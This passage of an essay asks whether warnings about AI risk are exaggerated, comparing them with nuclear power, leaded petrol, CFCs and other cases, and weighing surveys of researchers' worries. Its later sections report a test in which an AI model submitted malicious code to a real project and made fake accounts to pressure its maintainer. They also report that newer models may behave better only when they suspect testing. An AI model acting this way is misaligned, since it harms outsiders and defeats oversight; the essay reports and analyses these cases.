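People who think risk advocates exaggerate often point to technologies that frightened the public and turned out to be worth having. Their main example is nuclear power. Risk advocates can reply with leaded petrol or asbestos, which kept harming people long after the first warnings.

### Nuclear power

Alexander's argument about betting was a reply to a comparison in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI. Aaronson recalled that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his view, they tied nuclear power up in bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and helped cause climate change.

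Aaronson took this as a lesson about certainty, not as proof that AI is safe, and he declined to endorse any detailed forecast of AI's future, happy or grim. He wrote that he might accept up to a 2% risk of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI that low.

The death rates support him. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes nearly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, oil more than 18 and gas nearly 3, according to Canary Media's *Which power sources are most deadly?*, which draws on the same analysis. An earlier version of the comparison put nuclear at one death per 33 terawatt-hours, which makes coal about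 800 times as deadly. The true gap is probably wider, because the fossil-fuel figures leave out climate change and come from European plants with good pollution controls.

Nuclear plants also became much more expensive to build. The Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) puts the cost of American plants begun in the late 1960s at $1,000 per kilowatt or less, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that costs across 107 American plants more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Even plants of the same standard design cost more as companies built more of them, although practice usually makes a technology cheaper.

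### Who made nuclear power expensive?

Aaronson's argument works only if most of that increase came from safety rules, and the rules came from activists. Decent evidence supports the first part. Regulators had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The Institute for Progress explains that regulators often changed requirements while a plant was being built, so crews had to tear out finished work and engineers had to redesign whatever was connected to it. A 1980 study attributed a 176% rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

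Some of the new rules for nuclear plants were sensible. Designers had ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. Engineers thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely, but the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial one in 1979, when the industry had relatively little operating experience.

Eash-Gates and colleagues found a more mixed set of causes. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and administration. Safety rules and poor management both raised these expenses. Workers surveyed at six plants blamed more than a quarter of their unproductive time on missing tools and materials.

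To separate the causes, they studied the containment building in detail. This airtight shell keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails. Interruptions by safety staff accounted for about 30% of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Research and redesign accounted for about another 30%, and much of the rest came from crews becoming less productive for other reasons. The Institute for Progress cites the 30% as a minimum for regulation's share of plant costs in general, but the figure covers only one building, whose direct cost was 3% to 4% of the total. Regulation's share could be higher, since some of the redesign was also meant to improve safety, or lower in parts of the plant where safety mattered less.

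American utilities backed away from nuclear power partly because of public opposition, but also because they were short of money. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that utilities were already doing so before Three Mile Island. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. High oil prices had drained their finances, inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast.

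Activists were not the only opponents of nuclear power. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when the growth of nuclear power dropped sharply, especially in democracies. Fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American politicians, and members of Congress who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other questions of public safety.

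Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through dirtier air, but they warn against taking the number literally. The estimate leaves out any accidents the unbuilt plants might have had. It also assumes, as Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* explains, that countries would have kept building at the earlier pace if Chernobyl had not happened, adding 389 more plants. That is a generous assumption for the United States, where orders had collapsed a decade earlier.

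Germany offers a cleaner test because it closed working plants, so construction costs can't explain the closures. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant data to work out what replaced the reactors that Germany shut after the Fukushima accident of 2011. They found that the replacement was mostly coal and imported electricity, and they put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. A government would have to overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident by a wide margin to justify the closures.

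Aaronson is right that fear of nuclear power led to deaths, though he overstates how much activists contributed to its decline. It is less clear that the activists' warnings were false. They said that reactors could melt down, and reactors did, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. But they mostly failed to compare that danger with the danger of burning coal. Nuclear power therefore supports the claim that protection can backfire more than the claim that people who warn about technology invent the threat.

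The comparison applies only partly to AI. German officials in 2011 could look up the health effects of coal smoke. No such data exist on how many lives advanced AI will save, so the harm from holding it back, though real, is much harder to estimate. The worst nuclear accident so far also left nearly everyone in the world alive to learn from it, while an AI catastrophe might not.

### Warnings that people ignored

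Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year, several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 public-health scientists told a government conference that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. The industry said there was no proof of that, and sales resumed. Most rich countries didn't begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

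Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced as a safer replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers objected that this was only a theory. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, worse than the models had predicted, and two years later governments agreed to cut production. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for risk advocates, since the warning came from theory before anyone had observed the damage. But Molina and Rowland had a chemical mechanism that other laboratories could check, and forecasts of AI catastrophe are based on nothing as precise.

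Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, was inadequately tested. A West German company began selling it in 1957, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations before the company withdrew it in 1961. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, had kept it off the American market because she found the safety data inadequate. She didn't know that it caused birth defects, but she insisted that the applicant show it was safe. If it had been safe, critics of slow drug approval would have had a reasonable complaint against her.

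### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has gathered many more such cases. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained 14 case studies and concluded that authorities had ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. One of the hazards was asbestos, which has led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from a single cancer, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Prospect's review of the book, *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), called the precautionary principle "the cowardice of a pampered society", which is very close to the charge of safetyism.

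All 14 cases involved too little caution. The editors had asked industry for examples of too much caution, but found none they thought suitable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tried to fill this gap with Hansen and Tickner's chapter.

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. Most came from a few authors who thought regulation had gone too far. Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence", that the danger did not exist. The term comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67% to 95%. For each case they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, then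 journal articles. Their full list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting on one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
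| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

Swine flu is the most instructive of the four. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic, so the government decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, apparently because its leaders thought distribution would take too long once people were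 falling ill. Officials had reasonable grounds to fear an epidemic, given the evidence they had, but they mistakenly treated preparing for one and vaccinating everyone as a single decision.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count supports a weaker conclusion, because they define false alarms narrowly. The Scientific Alliance, in a critique published by Cambridge Network, objected that a scare counts only if a regulator acts on it. The false link between the MMR vaccine and autism led many British parents to leave their children unprotected against measles, yet it isn't on the list of four false alarms. Still, adding all 11 unregulated cases would bring the total to only 15 out of 88.

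A bigger difficulty is that a risk can be real and the response to it still excessive. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. Anyone who said it was harmless was wrong, but that doesn't show that any particular rule was worth its cost. Their discussion of nuclear power covers accidents, waste and expense, but doesn't count the deaths from coal. In Aaronson's argument, those deaths are the main reason to call the opposition to nuclear power a mistake.

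The 32 unsettled cases could also change category. Showing that something is harmless is much harder than showing that it is harmful, and Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The table does show that many of the examples critics of regulation collected do not hold up as cases of imaginary danger. But the 88 cases are not a random sample of warnings, so 4 in 88 is not an estimate of how often warnings are false.

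### Why the choice of cases decides the result

Like nuclear power, AI is a useful technology that many people find frightening. It also resembles leaded petrol, in that the companies selling it do much of the research on its safety. Writers will conclude that AI warnings are probably inflated if they start from nuclear power, or probably being ignored if they start from leaded petrol.

*Kelly Bets On Civilization* uses a deliberately extreme example. If Osama bin Laden were setting up a laboratory to make a supervirus, he could argue that fear of progress has usually done more harm than progress. Nobody would have to accept that argument, because the laboratory's purpose would matter far more than the average record of science. Alexander concedes that opponents of every technology have a story about why theirs is the exception, so the details of that story have to be convincing.

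A fairer comparison would start with a list of warnings made at some date, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow up on all of them. The critics' collections and the agency's first volume instead contain cases chosen after their outcomes were known.

Even with a fair list of past warnings, it would be hard to tell whether the ones people heeded were correct. The agency considered the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, as a possible false alarm. Programmers had spent years repairing old software, and then very little went wrong, which could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked.

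No list of earlier warnings and their outcomes can include human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. The record can therefore show how often people overestimate the danger of ordinary accidents and illnesses, which is relevant to how far to trust their judgement. It provides very little evidence about the odds of a disaster that would leave no record.

### The "technopanic"

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that the public debate on AI is a "technopanic", by which they mean an intense public, political or academic response to a new technology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher, and Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley work at think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute respectively. They worry that frightening language will push politicians to adopt rules that stop useful innovation.

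In their account, the panic grew in stages. In 2022 a Google engineer said that a chatbot was sentient. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and the story became one of the paper's most read. Open letters about extinction followed that spring, and by June *Time* had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. They blame the panic on competition for readers, which rewards the outlets that make the wildest claims.

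Most of their evidence on rhetoric consists of quotations from essays and opinion columns. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, called for an indefinite ban on AI. The historian Yuval Harari and two co-authors feared that AI would swallow human culture. They also quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks and the columnist Peggy Noonan.

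The collection shows that some people made very extreme proposals and that leading newspapers and magazines printed them. It can't show how common such views are among risk advocates, because it includes only passages chosen for being extreme. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues acknowledge that many critics of AI have argued in a "levelheaded fashion", but a reader can't tell from the quotations whether those critics are the majority. Someone could make a similar collection of quotations from AI enthusiasts, starting with Andreessen's manifesto.

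An alarming tone does not show that a claim is wrong. Tegmark wrote that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity through competence and badly chosen goals, not malice. This argument about cause and effect may be mistaken, but it still needs an answer. Cuenco worried largely about economic security, which has little to do with extinction.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list calls for sweeping regulation as one sign of technopanic. Using this as a test is circular, since anyone who honestly concluded that AI was very dangerous would call for strong measures. Ignoring trade-offs, another sign on their list, is a better test. Yudkowsky's judgement that his proposal was worth the risk of nuclear war is alarming, but he stated the trade-off openly.

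### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

One warning about AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. The company published a small version and held back the full one, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by then.

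As a prediction about GPT-2, OpenAI's warning was close to a false alarm. The precaution also did little harm. It delayed the full release of one model by nine months, with smaller versions released in stages, and two graduate students published their own copy before the delay was over. At most, the episode shows that a leading developer was too quick to expect harm. It can't discredit warnings about extinction, because OpenAI never said that GPT-2 might end the world.

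The fear looks more accurate as a prediction about GPT-2's successors. By early 2023 Aaronson was designing his hidden marks for AI-written text to discourage cheating, spam and mass-produced propaganda. He also warned that if experts called every rude or mistaken chatbot answer a dangerous failure, the public would learn to dismiss AI safety just when the problems might be getting serious. He wanted to reserve such language for cases in which someone was harmed or got help in causing harm. That is good advice about chatbots that insult people, but it would not work for a danger whose first clear case might leave no chance to respond.

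Sceptics have also made poor predictions about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that title, Aaronson recalls that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues in computer science thought worries about superhuman AI were comically premature. Less than two decades later, he described AI as already transforming the world. Yudkowsky was closer than they were about how capable AI would become, but that doesn't settle whether he is right about what it will do to people.

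### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The decision was much like OpenAI's in 2019. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful, so outside checks mattered.

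Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Hackers need to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it by turning it into a working attack. Epoch found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better at finding them in practice.

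This warning held up better than the one about GPT-2, though part of it remains unproven. The restriction makes the warning harder to judge, because a lack of disasters could mean that the model was less dangerous than Anthropic said or that keeping it from criminals worked. Two months after restricting that model, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A company that treated safety as sacred would probably not have done this so soon.

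The case shows that AI can already help attackers in ways that outsiders can measure. An attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people, but causing extinction would take many more steps, and skill at exploiting software is relevant to only some of them. For example, that skill could help an AI escape its developers' control, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to try.

### An attack on a real project

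A July 2026 test came closer to the loss of control that risk advocates describe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted.

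The institute then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance does not explain what it did. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

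The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, which ordinary users can't do, so critics can fairly call the conditions unusual. But the model did deceive and attack an outsider, and before 2023 people could describe such behaviour only in thought experiments. Hobart and Huber's complaint that the fears rest on speculation is weaker now than when they made it.

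Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved in general, or only when they suspect that someone is watching. Alexander feared a faulty AI that pretends to work well, and a test that the model recognises can't rule that out.

The incident makes one step of Yudkowsky's argument more believable, the one in which a capable system knowingly does something its developers would not want. It doesn't show that the later steps, which end in extinction, would follow. The attack was on one project, and people discovered it and could study it afterwards. A catastrophe of the kind he predicts would need a model that could hide its plans and defeat every attempt to stop it.

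### A flood of software flaws

If AI had made hacking much easier, software security figures would probably show it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

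An opponent of regulation can point out that the share of flaws used by attackers has held steady, while a risk advocate can point to the rising total number of flaws. If the share stayed at 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers used, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The danger would increase, but by much less than the headline total suggests.

Most of these flaws were already in the software before anyone recorded them, and a company can repair one only after somebody finds it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). It credited language models for the volume. To that extent, the ability that worried Anthropic is making software safer.

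Repairs may not keep up, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the people responsible for the software. An attacker with a similar model might find the others before they are repaired.

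These figures suit a test of near-term warnings because they come out regularly and could support either side. If the exploited share rose as capable models spread, the people who urged restrictions would look right about cybercrime, and if it fell as repairs caught up, they would look too pessimistic. Neither result would be strong evidence about extinction, which depends less on the number of software flaws than on whether people can keep control of the systems that find them.

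## What surveys say about who worries and why

Critics who think risk advocates exaggerate sometimes argue that people who fear an AI catastrophe are anxious by nature and would fear any powerful new technology. Lukianoff and Haidt similarly attributed the campus demands for protection to distorted habits of thought.

### Measuring safetyism

Psychologists have tested that explanation on students. Jared Celniker and three colleagues surveyed 786 students at the University of California, Irvine, according to *Cognitive distortions linked to safetyism beliefs, support for trigger warnings* (Sanchez, 2022). The students rated their agreement with safetyist beliefs, such as that emotional discomfort is dangerous or that speech can be violence. One item, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Trigger Warnings*, was that intentions don't matter and "only the emotional impact of those words on the listener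 matters". The students also reported how often they fell into ten common cognitive distortions, such as catastrophizing or treating a feeling as a fact.

Students who reported more distortions agreed more strongly with the safetyist beliefs, even after Celniker and colleagues accounted for other traits, including resilience and analytical thinking. This correlation fits Lukianoff and Haidt's account, but Celniker and colleagues warned that the distortions might not cause the beliefs, and that distorted thinking might go with extreme beliefs of any kind. They also wrote the safetyism scale themselves, for this one study.

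The bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that the scale is about words and hurt feelings. A student could believe that speech is violence and feel relaxed about superintelligence, or the reverse. Nobody seems to have given this scale, or a similar one, to people who worry about an AI catastrophe, so the evidence on whether a fearful outlook explains their worry is indirect.

### How worried AI researchers are

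Worry about AI risk is common among AI researchers, which would be surprising if it came mainly from timid people. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

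The next survey, in 2024, covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Concern does not seem to have faded since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

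Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way the questions in Grace's surveys raise the prospect of extinction. The results may also be skewed, because only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied, and frightened researchers may have been more likely to do so.

Grace answers both points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Grace also looked separately at researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than humans, and their median estimate was 5%, the same as the whole group's.

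That last result is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the 5% figure. It also makes the figure a weaker forecast, because people who have barely considered a question can't have much insight into the answer.

The estimates also depend on wording. The median was 5% when Grace and colleagues asked about future AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% when they asked a different random group about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second danger is only one part of the first, so its probability can't be higher. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but still treats them as a reason to investigate the danger.

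Work by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, suggests a much larger effect. They showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people were asked in the usual way. Grace points out that nobody seems to have replicated the finding, and doubts that someone who meant 0.0001% would write 5%.

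These differences matter for policy. The hypothetical one-year delay discussed earlier became worthwhile at a starting risk of about 4%. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% would narrowly favour that delay, one who says 10% would favour it by a wide margin, and one who says one in a million would reject it.

### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing about AI worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, and that the public debate gives existential risk too much prominence.

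Their response rate was lower than Grace's. They invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4% of them. The two surveys don't really conflict, because they asked different questions. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. A researcher who gives that 5% estimate and also thinks AI is worth having has accepted a trade-off that a safetyist would refuse.

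About half the researchers thought that AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who expect AI to become very powerful may tend to see both more to gain and more to lose, which would explain this combination better than a timid temperament would.

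A separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found something similar. About 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. This combination is unusual because people who find a technology risky generally rate its benefits lower too, a pattern that Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, trace to research from the 1990s. If dread were shaping the scientists' judgement, more of them would probably follow that pattern. However, the survey measured views of AI's social impact in general, and a scientist who sees high risks may be thinking of job losses.

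Some of the most worried people work on the systems they worry about. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed, who came from AI companies and universities, counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that AI could bring "a dramatically better future", and they wanted the option to buy time.

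### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Risk advocates have their own psychological theory, that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The groups' disagreement about danger follows fairly naturally from their different views of what AI is, so it can be explained without supposing that either group is more fearful.

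The people who saw AI as a tool also knew less about safety research. Field tested the experts on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field also tested them on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among experts who knew that idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

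Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The data fit that theory only loosely. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. They were far more worried than everyone else and knew the terms better, so they may account for much of the correlation.

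Causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field gave the experts a short passage to read, chosen at random from four, then asked for their views again and found they had barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

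Even in this sample, the experts were less polarised than the public debate. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The safety researchers mostly wanted AGI built "eventually, but not soon".

### An audience at Harvard

Much higher figures than Grace's circulate, and some of them reflect who answered more than how great the danger is. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people who came to a talk Soares gave at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 50% before the talk and 70% after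 it.

The 50% is ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, and the audience answered before Soares spoke. Some of the gap comes from the question, which told them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023. But people who attend a lecture with that title are likely to be worried already.

The poll also included the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, word for word, and 93% of the audience agreed with it before the talk. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The audience included four undergraduates, so these figures compare quite different groups, a problem with quoting figures from any such event.

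Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These results can't show whether the lecture spread alarm among people who couldn't evaluate it, as a critic could argue, or informed them of a real danger, because either would raise newcomers' estimates.

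### Anxiety and the end of the world

Research on personality gives the critics slightly more support. *Attitudes towards AI*, a study of personality and opinions about AI, cites earlier findings that neurotic people felt more uneasy after meeting a humanlike robot, with a similar pattern for self-driving cars. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, suggests that a tendency to see uncertain events as catastrophes may reinforce distress about AI and human survival. Both papers concern how people feel about AI, which can differ from how likely they think a disaster is, since someone could put the chance of extinction at 20% and remain calm.

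A study of apocalyptic belief comes closest to testing the critics' theory. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) report that one-third of Americans expect the world to end within their lifetime. Particle.news reports in *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America* that Americans who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk in every kind of threat the psychologists asked about, from economic to technological. They were also more supportive of sweeping action. Petrova (2026) notes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that AI was one of the global threats they were asked about.

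This suggests that some people have a general expectation of disaster, which they apply to AI along with everything else. It doesn't establish that risk advocates are among them, because Billet and colleagues studied the general public, few of whom have ever campaigned about AI. There is also some circularity, since anyone who concluded from the evidence that AI might soon destroy humanity would count as believing in a near, human-caused end.

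People can hold apocalyptic beliefs without being fearful. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. That description might fit some AI enthusiasts as well as some people who warn against AI.

Ordinary people don't seem to treat safety from AI as sacred either. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to rate possible effects of AI and found that perceived benefits influenced respondents' overall verdicts more than perceived risks did. Americans polled in September 2026 wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.

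### What risk advocates think of other technologies

If safetyism made risk advocates generally fearful, they should also oppose other technologies and projects that carry some risk. Their defenders say that many of them want more nuclear power, faster medical research and more house building, each of which means accepting some danger or disruption in return for a benefit.

Several writers who take AI risk seriously fit this description. Alexander regrets that activists blocked nuclear power, and Bostrom favours moving fairly fast even on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner co-wrote the paper arguing that faster growth can make humanity safer. He also wrote *Situational Awareness*, which Field used as the emotionally vivid passage in the reading test.

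These examples show that people can worry about AI without fearing technology in general. It's unclear how common this is among risk advocates, because nobody seems to have surveyed them about nuclear power, medicine or housing. The examples are all prominent writers from circles that admire technology. People who joined the cause for other reasons, such as dislike of large technology companies, may well be more cautious about everything.

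A critic could also make the narrower claim that these people are safetyists only about AI. That is possible, since someone can drive recklessly and still refuse a vaccine. But a generally fearful outlook wouldn't explain why they fear AI and not nuclear reactors. The obvious explanation is that they believe something about AI that they don't believe about reactors, and the critic has to show that this belief is wrong.

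In a better survey, researchers could ask risk advocates, opponents of AI regulation and members of the public to estimate dangers whose size is known, such as deaths from nuclear power and coal or the side effects of common vaccines. They could add a standard measure of anxiety and Celniker's questions about distorted thinking. If risk advocates overestimated the familiar dangers more than the other groups did, the critics' theory would have real support.

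### Why motives can't settle the matter

Even if a survey found that every risk advocate was unusually anxious, that would not change how dangerous AI is. A passenger who is terrified of flying may still be right that the engine is on fire. Rejecting a belief merely because of how people came to hold it is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) applies the point to climate change. Many people find apocalyptic stories fascinating, and some probably enjoy predictions of climate breakdown for that reason. But climate scientists expect serious harm because they have evidence for it. According to the essay, it is probably too soon to judge whether the experts who predict doom from AI are also responding to good evidence.

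Knowing someone's psychology can still help you judge how much to trust their warnings. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then an anxious person warns you about it. If that person raises the alarm about 90% of real dangers and 80% of imaginary ones, then by Bayes' rule the chance rises only to about 11%. If they raised the alarm about only 10% of imaginary dangers, it would rise to 50%. The anxious person's warning therefore provides almost no evidence, though the danger may still be real.

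The same test applies to people who aren't worried. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could lower AI researchers' estimates, since people who think a technology may kill everyone are less likely to work on it. Someone whose income depends on AI may also find reassuring arguments easier to believe.

How much this matters depends on how far the case for worry relies on trusting the people who make it. Price answered the Pascal's mugging objection by citing experts' probability estimates, and that answer would be much weaker if those experts were alarmists by temperament. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that a model attacked a real software project doesn't depend on the temperament of the people who reported it, because other researchers can examine what the model did.

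## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hype critics say that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from harms that AI already causes. This complaint would hold even if every risk advocate were calm and sincere. If this distraction argument is right, it supports one version of the claim that protection makes people less safe, because guarding against a disaster that may never come would leave people exposed to fraud and discrimination now.

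### The argument as its proponents make it

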